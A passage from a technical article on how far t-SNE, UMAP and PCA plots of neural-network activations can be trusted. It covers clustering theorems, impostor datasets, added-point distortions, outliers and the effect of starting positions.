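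*The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics* (Kobak and Berens, 2019) recommends starting from the points' positions in a PCA plot, and openTSNE now does so by default. Poličar and colleagues cite work showing that this usually arranges the groups more coherently than a random start. It also makes the result easier to reproduce, but a reproducible arrangement can still be wrong. For example, no flat plot can keep ten equally spaced class means the same distance from one another.

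t-SNE finds a position for each dot but no rule for turning a new activation vector into a position. Someone who has plotted 5,000 training images therefore can't simply add 1,000 test images to a standard plot. Running t-SNE on all 6,000 would work, but the old dots would move. Poličar and colleagues offer a compromise: the program keeps the old dots fixed and optimises only the new ones. The old dots can't make room, so the repulsion on a new dot may be too strong, and they increase the attraction by a factor of 1.5 to compensate.

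### How PCA and UMAP differ

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a cloud of points varies most and plots each point's coordinates along the first two. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) consider PCA plots particularly easy to interpret. Each axis is a fixed weighted sum of the layer's units, a new image can be placed by computing the same sums, and no two dots are farther apart than their activation vectors. But the plot omits all variation outside its two directions. In a layer that has collapsed to ten equally spaced points, the variance is the same in nine directions, so two of them cover only 22% of it. An unlucky but valid choice of two directions puts six of the ten classes on exactly the same spot.

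UMAP is closer to t-SNE. It links each point to its nearest neighbours in a weighted graph, then pulls linked dots together and pushes others apart. Unlike t-SNE, it doesn't divide each affinity by a total over all pairs, and *ActUp* (2023) found that this normalisation affects the overall structure of the groups and the spaces between them. UMAP's reputation for preserving large-scale structure better may come largely from its default starting positions, which it calculates from the neighbour graph. *Statistical embedding* (2021) describes experiments by Kobak and Linderman in which UMAP did as badly as t-SNE when both started randomly, and t-SNE did as well as UMAP when both had an informative start. UMAP's groups also tend to look more compact, with more white space between them. According to Poličar and colleagues, t-SNE produces similar plots if the exaggeration stays on in the later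 steps, so the white space depends partly on how the program balances pulls and pushes.

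## When groups in a t-SNE plot match clusters in the data

t-SNE's cost function refers only to pairs of points, not to clusters. A plotted group could therefore be an artefact, and a real cluster could fail to appear. Mathematicians have proved that, under certain conditions, well-separated clusters do appear as separate groups. But these proofs start from data that has clusters. They don't prove the converse, that a group in the plot must come from a cluster.

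### Conditions that guarantee separate groups

Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, Provably*, analysed early exaggeration, t-SNE's opening phase, with a factor of $\beta$. They assume that any two points $i$ and $j$ in the same cluster $C$ have an affinity of at least

$$p_{ij} \ge \frac{1}{10\,n\,|C|}$$

where $n$ is the number of points and $|C|$ the size of the cluster. A point that divided its affinity evenly among its own cluster would give each pair about $1/(n|C|)$, so the condition requires a tenth of that. They also assume that the dots start in a square 0.02 wide, and that the step size $s$ (which absorbs the 4 in the gradient) satisfies

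$$\frac{1}{100} \le \beta s \sum_{j \in C} p_{ij} \le \frac{9}{10}$$

The diameter of the cluster's dots then shrinks exponentially until it is at most

$$c\,s\,\Big(\beta \sum_{j \notin C} p_{ij} + \frac{1}{n}\Big)$$

for some constant $c$. The sum is the point's affinity to other clusters, so the bound is only useful if that affinity is very small.

The proof relies on the dots starting close together. While they are all in a tiny square, every weight $w_{ij}$ on the plot is between 0.9 and 1, and the repulsion is negligible. Each step therefore moves a dot towards a weighted average of its own cluster's dots. If a large cluster's affinity is spread evenly over its members and $\beta s = n/10$, each step moves every dot about a tenth of the way to the middle of its group, and after 50 steps the group has shrunk to about 0.5% of its original width.

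The theorem covers only the opening phase, called early exaggeration, but most of the clustering may happen then. When Linderman and Steinerberger ran t-SNE on 10,000 MNIST digits with their own settings, nearly all the clustering happened during this phase, and the later steps mostly rearranged the groups.

Nothing in this argument prevents two clusters from shrinking onto the same spot. Linderman and Steinerberger thought this extremely unlikely from a random start. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, proved that it almost never happens under stricter conditions. For some number $\gamma > 0$, each cluster $C$ must have a squared length $b_C$ such that:

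- any two points in $C$ have a squared distance of at least $b_C/(1+\gamma)$;
- every point in $C$ has at least 51% of its cluster within a squared distance of $b_C$;
- points in different clusters $C$ and $C'$ have a squared distance of at least $(1+\gamma\log n)\max\{b_C, b_{C'}\}$.

A small $\gamma$ requires the distances within a cluster to be nearly equal, while a larger $\gamma$ lets them vary more but requires wider gaps between clusters. With 6,000 points, points in different clusters must be at least 1.4 times $\sqrt{b_C}$ apart for $\gamma = 0.1$, and 3.1 times for $\gamma = 1$. The number of clusters, $k$, must also be small compared with $n^{1/5}$, and every cluster must be at least a tenth of the average size. Under these conditions and with suitable settings, t-SNE has at least a 99% chance of placing every dot at least twice as far from every dot outside its cluster as from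 any dot inside it.

To prove this, Arora and colleagues track the centre of each group. Two dots in the same cluster pull on each other equally hard, so these pulls cancel in the average, and only weak forces from other clusters move the centre. A random start leaves the centres at least about $1/(k^2\sqrt n)$ apart, and the groups shrink before the centres can drift that far. The centres stay close to their random starting positions, so the arrangement of the groups at this stage is nearly random.

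A collapsed penultimate layer satisfies the conditions on distances. Suppose the squared distances within each class vary by a factor of up to 100, which $\gamma = 99$ allows. With 6,000 images, the classes must then be about $29\sqrt{b_C}$ apart. A layer reaches that ratio if its classes shrink far enough.

But the theorem's settings are far from the usual ones. The exaggeration factor must be much larger than $k^2\sqrt n \log n$ but much smaller than $n$. With ten clusters, the lower bound is below the upper one only when there are more than about two million points, and "much larger" requires even more. Most programs use a factor of 12 on a few thousand points. The theorem therefore helps explain why t-SNE works, but it doesn't guarantee that the groups in an ordinary plot match clusters in the data.

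Arora and colleagues also prove a weaker result for two Gaussian clouds with the same centre, one between 1.5 and 10 times as wide as the other. When the data has many dimensions, the tighter cloud forms a visible group in the t-SNE plot with few errors. But the wider cloud surrounds the tighter one in the original space, so with enough points no flat boundary can separate them. A separate group in a t-SNE plot therefore doesn't prove that the classes are linearly separable, even when the group matches a real cluster.

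The third analysis, by Cai and Ma (2022), in *Theoretical Foundations of t-SNE for Visualizing High-Dimensional Clustered Data*, connects t-SNE to spectral clustering, an older method that finds clusters from the eigenvectors of a matrix. The matrix is the graph Laplacian $L$, which acts on a list of dot positions $y$ as follows:

$$(Ly)_i = \sum_j p_{ij}(y_i - y_j)$$

When there is no repulsion and all $w_{ij}$ are close to 1, one step of early exaggeration replaces $y$ by $y - \beta s L y$. This multiplies the part of $y$ along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $1 - \beta s \lambda$. Repeating such a step is called power iteration, and Cai and Ma prove that early exaggeration becomes equivalent to power iteration as the number of points grows.

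In the four-point example, the affinities were 0.224 within a pair and 0.013 between pairs. The Laplacian's eigenvalue is 0.474 for differences within a pair and 0.052 for the difference between the pairs. With $\beta s = 1$, five steps reduce the differences within a pair to 4% of their original size but leave 77% of the difference between the pairs, so the pairs are easy to tell apart. After 100 steps, the difference between the pairs would also shrink to 0.5%, so exaggeration without repulsion separates the pairs only if it stops early enough.

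The condition for success is a spectral gap, with one eigenvalue near zero for each cluster and all the others clearly larger. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes a guarantee that t-SNE keeps clusters separate if this gap is large enough. Cai and Ma find that after exaggeration ends, the groups repel one another and the whole plot expands before it settles. For strongly clustered data, the opening phase may be unnecessary. According to *Large data limits and scaling laws for tSNE* (2024), a program can start from the Laplacian's eigenvectors instead and continue with ordinary t-SNE.

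### Groups in random data

Linderman and Steinerberger also claim that if the data is clustered and t-SNE, run with a large exaggeration factor and small steps, produces $k$ groups, then the data has exactly $k$ clusters. But this assumes that the data has clusters, which is often what the reader of a plot wants to find out.

In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) tested t-SNE on data with no clusters. They drew 500 random points from a single Gaussian cloud in 100 dimensions. The plot showed pronounced clumps at a perplexity of 2, but the same points were spread out almost evenly at a perplexity of 30.

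The clumps probably come from chance differences in distance. Two random points in this cloud are typically about 14 apart, with a standard deviation of about 1, so a point's nearest neighbours are only slightly closer than the other points. At a perplexity of 2, nearly all of the point's affinity still goes to a few of those neighbours. The affinities then contain small, tightly connected sets of points even though the cloud has no clusters. Linderman and Steinerberger's theorem is about affinities, not the original distances, so t-SNE may be drawing these sets correctly.

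Higher perplexity is not always better. Wattenberg and colleagues also plotted two widely separated clusters. Both appeared at perplexities between 5 and 50, though with very different shapes. At a perplexity of 2, local variations dominated the plot, and at 100 the clusters merged because the perplexity was not smaller than the number of points. They also plotted two loops linked in three dimensions, which appeared completely separate at low perplexity and connected at high perplexity.

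Stopping too early can also produce strange shapes. At a perplexity of 30, the two clusters looked like lines or single points when the researchers stopped after 10 to 120 steps. They recommend continuing until the plot stops changing, which took up to 5,000 steps in most of their examples.

t-SNE doesn't use the class labels, so colouring the dots by class is a useful check on a plot of a classifier's layer. With ten equally common classes, if the labels had nothing to do with the positions, a clump of ten dots would have a single colour about once in a billion times. Large patches of one colour are therefore strong evidence that images of that class are near one another in the layer. They are weaker evidence of empty space between the classes, since t-SNE can cut a continuous cloud into pieces.

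When one class forms several patches, colouring the points by class doesn't show whether the split reflects clusters in the data. Each digit formed several patches in the SVHN plots of Rauber and colleagues, and the contrast between light and dark digits was a plausible explanation. Without such a difference, the split could result from the choice of perplexity or the random start.

### Clusters that don't appear

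Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, found five datasets whose clusters t-SNE failed to show:

| Data | Points | Dimensions | t-SNE plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle records | 58,000 | 9 | diamond with many small groups |
| Engine records (IJCNN) | 126,701 | 22 | diamond with many small groups |
| Radar profiles of forests (Tomoradar) | 120,024 | 8,192 | diamond with many small groups |
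| Single-cell measurements | 1,000,000 | 17 | nearly a single ball |
| Simulated particle data (Higgs) | 11,000,000 | 28 | tangled "hairball" |

To check that the data had clusters, they sorted the affinity matrix by cluster label. In all five datasets, the high affinities fell mostly in blocks along the diagonal, so points had much more affinity to their own cluster than to others. They used a perplexity of 30 for the first two datasets and linked each point to its 50, 15 or 5 nearest neighbours for the other three. Each run had 10,000 steps, ten times the program's default.

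For the three smallest datasets, the major clusters still didn't appear with perplexities from 10 to 150 or with different tails for the curve that sets affinities on the plot. Poor optimisation may be the reason, since the program's standard step size is small for datasets this large. But two other optimisers, one of which sets the step size automatically, didn't bring out the clusters either.

The best evidence that the cost function itself is at fault comes from stochastic cluster embedding, a different method. Its plots showed the clusters clearly but scored worse on t-SNE's cost function than t-SNE's own plots did. For these datasets, a better optimiser would therefore move the dots away from the arrangement that shows the clusters. The tests didn't include leaving exaggeration on in the later steps, which makes groups more compact and might have helped.

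Yang, Chen and Corander then checked whether real data meets the theorems' conditions. The table gives the share of pairs within a cluster whose affinity is too low for Linderman and Steinerberger's condition. COIL20 is a common test set for t-SNE.

| Data | Perplexity 30 | Perplexity 100 | Perplexity 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COIL20 | 9.7% | 3.4% | 0.01% |
| MNIST, 10,000 digits | 46.5% | 21.7% | 2.2% |
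| MNIST, full set | 65.2% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Shuttle | 89.9% | 78.7% | 51.2% |
| Tomoradar | 90.6% | 79.4% | 55.9% |

High perplexity satisfies the condition more often, but the researchers warn that it also blurs the boundaries between clusters.

The condition is hard to meet because t-SNE concentrates each point's affinity on a small neighbourhood. In a class of 6,000 images, a program that computes affinities for only 90 neighbours per image leaves at least 97% of pairs within the class with no affinity. Moving the points in a class closer together doesn't help, because the Gaussian around each point shrinks too, so even a collapsed class could fail to meet the condition.

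These violations don't predict failure on their own. t-SNE separates the MNIST digits well, although 65% of the pairs in the full set violate the condition at a perplexity of 30. Linderman and Steinerberger also note that it is enough to meet a weaker condition, that each point have sufficient affinity to slightly more than half of its cluster. The 10,000 MNIST digits might come close to meeting it, but the Shuttle data wouldn't.

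The conditions on distances did even worse. Yang, Chen and Corander tried values of $\gamma$ from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{10}$, and none of the datasets they checked met the separation condition at any of those values. The condition is very sensitive to outliers, because $b_C$ must be large enough for every point in the cluster to have 51% of the others within range.

It also fails for long clusters, such as the two parallel lines from earlier, 100 units long and 1 unit apart. For a point at the end of a line, the nearest 51% of its cluster stretches about 51 units along the line, but the other line is only 1 unit away. Yet when Wattenberg and colleagues ran t-SNE on two parallel lines of 75 points each, with a little noise, the two long groups looked close to correct over a certain range of perplexities. The theorems' conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary. If a dataset neither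 meets them nor matches a known failure, we can only find out what t-SNE will do by testing it on that data.

### What a plane has no room for

No method can keep all the information about neighbours in two dimensions. Suppose a plot puts neighbours less than a distance $r$ apart and all other pairs at least $r$ apart. If a point's neighbours aren't neighbours of one another, any two of them must be more than 60 degrees apart as seen from that point, so the plot has room for at most five, while a layer with hundreds of dimensions has room for far more.

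Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, turn this kind of packing argument into general limits. They represent the data as a graph that links each point to its neighbours. For almost all graphs on $n$ points, a plot that keeps neighbours and non-neighbours apart in this way needs at least about $n/15$ dimensions, or more than 660 for 10,000 points. The problem is smaller for t-SNE, which uses small neighbourhoods, whereas a typical graph links about half of all pairs. If every point has the same small number of neighbours, the number of dimensions needed grows slightly more slowly than $\log n$, but a plot has only two or three dimensions however many points it shows.

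Snoeck and colleagues studied random graphs in which two points are linked with probability $p$ within a cluster and a lower probability $q$ between clusters. When $p = 1$ and the plot may place some neighbours farther apart than some non-neighbours, their lower limit depends on the number of clusters instead of the number of points, $n$. If the plot must leave a clear gap between neighbour and non-neighbour distances, the limit still grows with $\log n$ even when $p = 1$, because the links between clusters give each point its own set of neighbours.

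The problem goes away if each point's neighbours are exactly the other points in its cluster. Even a one-dimensional plot can then give each cluster its own spot. This is why, as Snoeck and colleagues point out, the limits on individual neighbours are compatible with the proof by Arora and colleagues about whole clusters. A t-SNE plot can therefore separate cats from trucks correctly and still put two cat images side by side that aren't close in the layer.

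### Exploration and stability checks

People usually defend these plots as tools for exploration. Researchers in many fields use low-dimensional plots to explore data without labels, as Kobak, Hamprecht and colleagues note in the report of a seminar that led to the review by de Bodt and colleagues. For that purpose, a plot only has to suggest groups worth testing. A false lead requires one extra test, but researchers may not look for groups that a plot hides.

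t-SNE has a real advantage here. Arora and colleagues plotted a mixture of ten Gaussian clouds whose centres were only half a radius apart. PCA merged them into what looked like one cloud, while t-SNE separated them. When Yang, Steinhardt and Hu searched the merged CIFAR-10 classes, they also used t-SNE only to suggest groups and relied on a linear probe to confirm them.

Changing the perplexity and the random start can expose some false groups. In Wattenberg and colleagues' plots of random data, clumps that appeared at a perplexity of 2 disappeared at 30. They also plotted a knotted loop five times at a perplexity of 2. Two runs correctly produced a closed circle, but the other three broke the loop in different places. At a perplexity of 50, all five plots looked the same apart from rotations and reflections. If a gap appears in only some runs, the random start probably caused it.

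Agreement between runs is weaker evidence, because every run at one perplexity uses the same affinities and cost function, and an error in either can appear every time. *t-SNE, Forceful Colorings and Mean Field Limits* (2021) plotted graphs in which each of 40,000 points had the same number of neighbours, either 40, 400 or 4,000. A ring emerged although nothing in the data was circular. The paper attributes the ring entirely to t-SNE's cost function, so more random starts wouldn't reveal the problem.

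t-SNE plots made at different perplexities can also agree in missing real clusters. The major clusters in the Shuttle data stayed hidden at every perplexity that Yang, Chen and Corander tried, so someone who relied on agreement between plots would have concluded that those clusters didn't exist.

Agreement between runs is also almost automatic in programs that start from a PCA plot by default, such as openTSNE, because changing the random seed then has little effect. Even a second method may not be independent of t-SNE. Linderman and Steinerberger warn against using spectral clustering to confirm t-SNE's groups, because t-SNE's early exaggeration phase can behave almost like spectral clustering.

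A better control is to run t-SNE with the same settings on data known to have no clusters. For a hidden layer, this could be a single Gaussian cloud with the same number of points and covariance matrix as the activations. If its plot has equally distinct groups, the groups in the original plot aren't evidence of clusters. If it doesn't, the activations have some structure that the covariance matrix doesn't capture, but this could be a curved surface or uneven density instead of separate clusters.

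## Why gaps and sizes in a t-SNE plot do not measure separation

Even when every group in a t-SNE plot matches a real cluster, the white space between groups doesn't show how far apart the clusters are, and the area of a group doesn't show how tight its cluster is. Apart from the starting positions, t-SNE uses only the affinities from the data. Two layers with the same affinities therefore have the same possible plots, even if one separates its classes much better than the other.

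### Adding a constant to every squared distance

Suppose the squared distance between every pair of points grows by the same number $c$. The affinity from point $i$ to point $j$ becomes

$$\frac{e^{-(d_{ij}^2+c)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-(d_{ik}^2+c)/2\sigma_i^2}} = \frac{e^{-c/2\sigma_i^2}\,e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{e^{-c/2\sigma_i^2}\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}} = p_{j|i}$$

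The factor $e^{-c/2\sigma_i^2}$ appears in every term, so it cancels at any width. A given perplexity therefore yields the same widths as before.

Suppose a dataset has two classes, with a squared distance of 1 between images of the same class and 9 between images of different classes. The distances are then 1 and 3, and the silhouette score is 0.67. Adding 100 to every squared distance doesn't change the t-SNE plot, but the distances become 10.05 and 10.44, their ratio falls from 3 to about 1.04, and the silhouette score falls to 0.04.

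Points with these distances exist. We can construct them by giving each point its own extra axis and moving it $\sqrt{50}$ along that axis. Any two points then differ by $\sqrt{50}$ on two new axes, which adds 50 + 50 = 100 to their squared distance.

Random noise has almost the same effect. If each of $D$ units adds independent noise with variance $s^2$, every squared distance grows by about $2Ds^2$, plus or minus about $s^2\sqrt{8D}$. With 1,000 units and a variance of 0.05, the increase is 100 ± 4.5. With 10,000 units and a variance of 0.005, it is 100 ± 1.4, so the increase is closer to constant when the same total noise is spread over more units.

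### Shrinking one class

Rescaling cancels too, as in the earlier comparison of a loose class with a tighter one. If every distance within a well-separated class becomes $a$ times as long, so do the widths:

$$\frac{(a\,d_{ij})^2}{2(a\,\sigma_i)^2} = \frac{d_{ij}^2}{2\sigma_i^2}$$

Two classes of 500 images with the same arrangement will therefore usually form groups of about the same size in the plot, even if the images are typically 10 apart in one class and 0.01 apart in the other.

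This makes neural collapse hard to see in a t-SNE plot. Once the classes are well apart, the distances within them can shrink by another factor of 1,000 during training while the plotted groups stay the same size. Only if all the images in a class have exactly the same vector are their affinities all equal, and then the best plot puts them on one spot. Real networks leave tiny differences between the vectors, and t-SNE enlarges these until they fill the group.

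In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with data that is already two-dimensional, so a perfect plot is possible. t-SNE and UMAP separated the clusters but misrepresented their densities and the distances between them. Variants such as den-SNE and densMAP, which aim to preserve density, are better for comparing how spread out the classes are. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* also lists the loss of density information and exaggerated differences between clusters among the known faults of t-SNE and UMAP.

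### The same plot from strong and weak clusters

Bergam and colleagues generalize the first cancellation to a theorem. If a dataset is divided into clusters of at least two points each and has silhouette score $S$, then for every $0 < \epsilon \le 1$ there is another dataset with score $\epsilon S$ that has exactly the same t-SNE plots at every perplexity. Here "plots" means all arrangements at which the gradient of the cost is zero, so gradient descent can stop there.

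The proof moves gradually from the original data to points that are all equally far apart. For a number $C$ between 0 and 1, it shrinks all distances by a factor of $1-C$ and then adds $C$ to their squares:

$$d' = \sqrt{(1-C)^2 d^2 + C}$$

Neither step changes the plots. As $C$ approaches 1, every distance approaches 1 and the silhouette score approaches 0. The score changes continuously, so it takes every value in between. For the two classes above, the formula gives:

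| $C$ | Distance within a class | Distance between classes | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.66 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.954 | 0.995 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 0.9950 | 0.9954 | 0.0004 |

In the most extreme case, half of the dots in a plot share one spot and the other half share another, which gives a silhouette score of 1. Bergam and colleagues state that this plot can come from data with any score between 0 and 1. Their example starts from data in which each half also sits on a single point. Each of the $n$ points then has $n/2 - 1$ equally near neighbours, so the example works as described only if the perplexity is above $n/2 - 1$ (499 for 1,000 points). The general theorem has no such limit. For example, if 1,000 images have a score of 0.9, an impostor dataset with a score of 0.01 has the same plots at a perplexity of 30.

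They also built an impostor from a standard real dataset of 2,638 blood cells, each described by 50 numbers. They multiplied the squared distances between cells by a small number, added 1 to each result, and computed points with these new squared distances. The t-SNE plots of the original and the impostor were almost impossible to tell apart, although the impostor's clusters were much weaker.

An impostor keeps the order of the original distances, so every point has the same nearest neighbours, and a nearest-neighbour classifier makes the same predictions on both datasets. The plot correctly shows that cells in both datasets have neighbours of their own type, but the wide gaps it shows between types exist only in the original.

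Linear separability does not help distinguish the two. After the constant is added, the $n$ points span $n-1$ dimensions, so a flat boundary can divide them without error however we label them.

Very similar datasets can also have very different plots. Bergam and colleagues prove that for any two plots t-SNE can produce for $n$ points, and any percentage, however small, there are two datasets, one for each plot, whose squared distances agree to within that percentage. To demonstrate this, they started from 200 points that were all exactly 1 apart and made several versions whose squared distances agreed to within 1%. The plots looked very different.

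When the distances between points are all nearly equal, a change of less than 1% can completely reorder a point's neighbours, and t-SNE draws the new order as if the differences were large. If a layer's distances are this similar, small changes to its activations could therefore rearrange the plot.

### One added point can hide two clusters

t-SNE can also make clusters disappear. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussian clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clear groups. Then they added a single point at the mean of the data. The two groups in the t-SNE plot broke up, while a PCA plot hardly changed. The same thing happened with 1,000 and 5,000 points.

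The added point distorts the plot so much because, in many dimensions, each point in a cloud is closer to the cloud's centre than to the other points. In a single Gaussian cloud with 2,000 dimensions and a variance of 1 in each, two random points are about 63 apart, but each is only about 45 from the centre. If the two clouds aren't too far apart, the added point becomes the nearest neighbour of most other points. This reduces the affinity between points in the same cluster and pulls the other points towards the added one.

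Bergam and colleagues give an exact example for a perplexity of 1, where each point has affinity only to its nearest neighbour. In one dataset, all squared distances between points are 1, so the silhouette score is 0. In another, they are 1 within each of two equal-sized clusters and 3 between the clusters, so the score is 0.42. Adding each dataset's mean as an extra point makes the affinities of the two datasets identical, so a t-SNE plot cannot show which one had clusters.

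The clusters in the second dataset are almost as far apart, relative to their size, as this attack allows. If the squared distance between points is 1 within clusters and $b$ between them, the squared distance from the mean to each point is about $(1+b)/4$. The mean is therefore closer to each point than the other points in its cluster are only if $b$ is less than 3, which means that points in different clusters are at most about 1.73 times as far apart as points in the same cluster. With tighter clusters, the mean lies in the empty space between them and is not the nearest neighbour of any point.

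The researchers also tried the attack on 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, which RoBERTa, a trained language model, had turned into vectors of 1,024 numbers each. They made each added point by averaging a cluster mean with the vectors of ten random articles, so that it would link articles on different topics. Adding about 220 such points, or 10% of the data, could halve the silhouette score of the plotted articles, measured against their true topics. Someone has to design points like these, so ordinary images are unlikely to do as much harm. But a near-blank image, or an average of several images, might land near the middle of a layer's vectors and have a similar but smaller effect.

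### Outliers end up near the other dots

In the same experiment, the researchers instead added 1,100 distant outliers to the news articles, about one outlier for every two articles. These outliers did not damage the plotted clusters, because t-SNE absorbed them into the rest of the plot.

Bergam and colleagues measure how extreme an outlier is by finding the widest empty band with flat, parallel sides that fits between the outlier and all the other points. They divide the band's width by the diameter of the other points, or by 1 if that diameter is less than 1. In any plot where t-SNE can stop, this ratio is at most about 3.27 when there are many points. An image a million diameters away from the others in the layer can therefore be only about three diameters away in the plot.

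The limit comes from the minimum mentioned earlier, since even the most distant outlier has a total affinity of at least $1/(2n)$ in the data. On the plot, a dot's affinity to the others falls towards zero as it moves away. If it moves too far, its affinity on the plot drops below its affinity in the data, and the springs pull it back.

Actual plots stay far below the limit. In tests by Bergam and colleagues, t-SNE seldom gave an outlier a value above 0.2 and sometimes put it in the middle of the other dots, while PCA roughly preserved the original value. They also plotted 5,050 records of financial activity, including 50 fraudulent ones that were all outliers by their measure. t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records with the ordinary ones, while PCA kept most of them apart.

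Jeon and colleagues nevertheless rate t-SNE and UMAP as more suitable than PCA for finding outliers, partly because people in a user study found outliers most accurately with those two methods. Both results may be correct for the data involved, since a point just outside a cluster is easier to spot when the clusters are clear. But the fraud example shows that a real outlier can be plotted among ordinary points. With a classifier, an image unlike anything in the training set may appear at the edge of the cat group and look like a slightly unusual cat.

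### How far this applies to hidden layers

Most of these constructions need many dimensions. After we add a positive constant to all squared distances, $n$ points always span $n-1$ dimensions, so the activations of 5,000 images in a layer of 512 units can't be an exact impostor of this kind. They could still be an approximate one, as the example with random noise shows.

Many people use PCA to reduce the data to a few dozen dimensions before running t-SNE. The constant then no longer cancels exactly, because PCA discards most of the directions that contain it, and what is left differs from pair to pair. Bergam and colleagues tested this on 1,000 points from two Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions and on impostors of various strengths. The plots were no longer identical, but datasets with very different silhouette scores still produced similar plots.

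The cancellation can also help. Lee and Verleysen (2011), in *Shift-invariant similarities circumvent distance concentration in stochastic neighbor embedding and variants*, see it as a reason methods of this family do better than those that try to preserve distances. In high-dimensional data, noise tends to make all distances similar, and t-SNE ignores any part of the noise that is the same for every pair. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge this benefit. When they spread two Gaussian clouds over 250 to 4,000 dimensions, the distances became more and more alike, but t-SNE still showed two groups.

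In that case, the plot is arguably a better guide than the silhouette score. If 10,000 units each add noise with a variance of 0.005 to the earlier example of two classes with squared distances of 1 and 9, the silhouette score falls to about 0.04. But the class means are still about 2.8 apart, while the noise along the line between them has a standard deviation of only 0.07. A linear classifier using this direction would almost never make a mistake. The two neat groups in the plot would exaggerate the clustering but correctly suggest that the next layer can easily separate the classes.

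In the ImageNet networks that Kornblith and colleagues trained with ordinary softmax cross-entropy, the average cosine distance between two images of the same class was 65% of that between two random images. The squared straight-line distance between vectors of length 1 is twice their cosine distance, so images of different classes were only about 24% farther apart than images of the same class. In the networks trained with squared error, images of different classes were about 2.5 times as far apart as images of the same class. t-SNE might draw clean, separate groups for both kinds of network, and we couldn't tell from the width of the gaps which was which.

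The penultimate layer is probably less vulnerable to a single added point than a Gaussian cloud in 2,000 dimensions. Ansuini and colleagues estimated the layer's intrinsic dimension at 12 to 25. With so few dimensions, distances vary much more, and most images are closer to their neighbours than to the centre of the data. Early layers may be more vulnerable, but nobody in this literature seems to have tried the attack on the hidden layers of an image classifier.

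### Where the groups are in relation to one another

People often conclude that a network represents two classes similarly because their groups are side by side in the plot. How far this is justified depends partly on the points' starting positions.

Kobak and Berens tested this on 15,500 artificial points from 15 Gaussian clouds, grouped into three larger families. t-SNE with a random start showed the individual clouds clearly but scattered them regardless of family. The rank correlation between distances in the data and distances on the plot was 0.51, against 0.85 for PCA. Only 23% of each cloud's four nearest clouds in the data were still among its four nearest on the plot, against 100% for PCA. However, t-SNE kept 13% of each point's ten nearest neighbours, while PCA kept practically none. Starting t-SNE from the PCA positions markedly improved the rank correlation and the share of neighbouring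 clouds kept, but did not change the share of neighbouring points kept.

Kobak and Berens answer the objection that starting from PCA imposes an arrangement that didn't come from t-SNE. They argue that a random start imposes one too, and a worse one. This is a good argument for choosing PCA, but it doesn't show that the resulting arrangement is accurate. In one failure they describe, using data on cells from the mouse retina, a few rare and very distinct cell types ended up in the middle of the plot because they contributed too little variance to affect the first two principal directions. They recommend a second plot of only the class means, made with multidimensional scaling (MDS), which tries to match the distances themselves.

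Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, are much more pessimistic. They ranked the neighbours of each cell type by average distance, both in the original data and in t-SNE and UMAP plots made by the standard procedure. The correlation between the rankings was at most 0.4, and some rankings were reversed. They also picked out small groups of cells that were equidistant in the original data, some close together and others far apart. In two dimensions, both kinds of group were scattered in the same way. Within these groups, the ratio of the largest distance to the smallest was 4 to 200 times as high on the plot as in the data.

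Their best-known demonstration is a program that forces cells into the outline of an elephant. By their measures, the elephant preserved distances within and between cell types about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) reproduced this result in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, but objected that the measures do not account for neighbourhoods. In the t-SNE and UMAP plots, the nearest dots correctly predicted a cell's type more than 90% of the time, compared with less than 62% in the elephant and PCA plots.

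Both sides agree that the plots distort distances, but they disagree about whether the plots are useful for forming hypotheses. Lause and colleagues advise against using them for quantitative analysis. They also found that the cell types had a much higher silhouette score on the plot than in the original data. They see this as a sign that the original distances are too noisy to be worth preserving, which fits the advantage that Lee and Verleysen described. Because the two scores can differ this much, we can't use a silhouette score from the plot to estimate the score in the layer.

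Starting t-SNE from PCA is most useful in layers that are far from collapse, where the class means can be grouped by similarity, such as animals on one side and vehicles on the other. In a fully collapsed layer, it only makes an arbitrary arrangement reproducible.

### UMAP has similar problems

In *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure*, Kobak and Linderman used experiments to trace UMAP's better layouts to its starting positions. They stress that t-SNE with an informative start is still the same algorithm with the same cost function.

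*UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation. By default, UMAP starts from the eigenvectors of its neighbour graph, which already contain the large-scale layout. The later steps adjust one link at a time, so they refine this layout but can't create it from a random start. *ActUp* supports this with a test on 10,000 points from a "Swiss roll", a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions. Neither UMAP nor t-SNE could unroll it without starting from the eigenvectors.

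A PCA start may not be enough for such curved data. In the examples in *Generalizable Spectral Embedding with an Application to UMAP* (2025), UMAP preserved the overall structure when it started from eigenvectors, but split some clusters when it started from PCA. Kobak and Berens tested PCA on roughly spherical clouds and cell data, so the results don't conflict. The best start therefore depends on the shape of the data, which people usually don't know before they plot it.

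Bergam and colleagues also tested UMAP and found similar failures. The impostor of the blood-cell data again produced much the same groups as the original, but their positions changed, so the cancellation isn't exact for UMAP. The 200 nearly equidistant points again gave very different plots. Adding a single point distorted the plot less than in t-SNE, but adding several could change the shapes of the groups considerably. UMAP also hid distant outliers, and tended to put them deep inside clusters, whereas t-SNE put them at the edges. These findings come from experiments, not proofs, but they give no reason to trust the gaps in a UMAP plot more than those in a t-SNE plot.

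### How often people misread these plots

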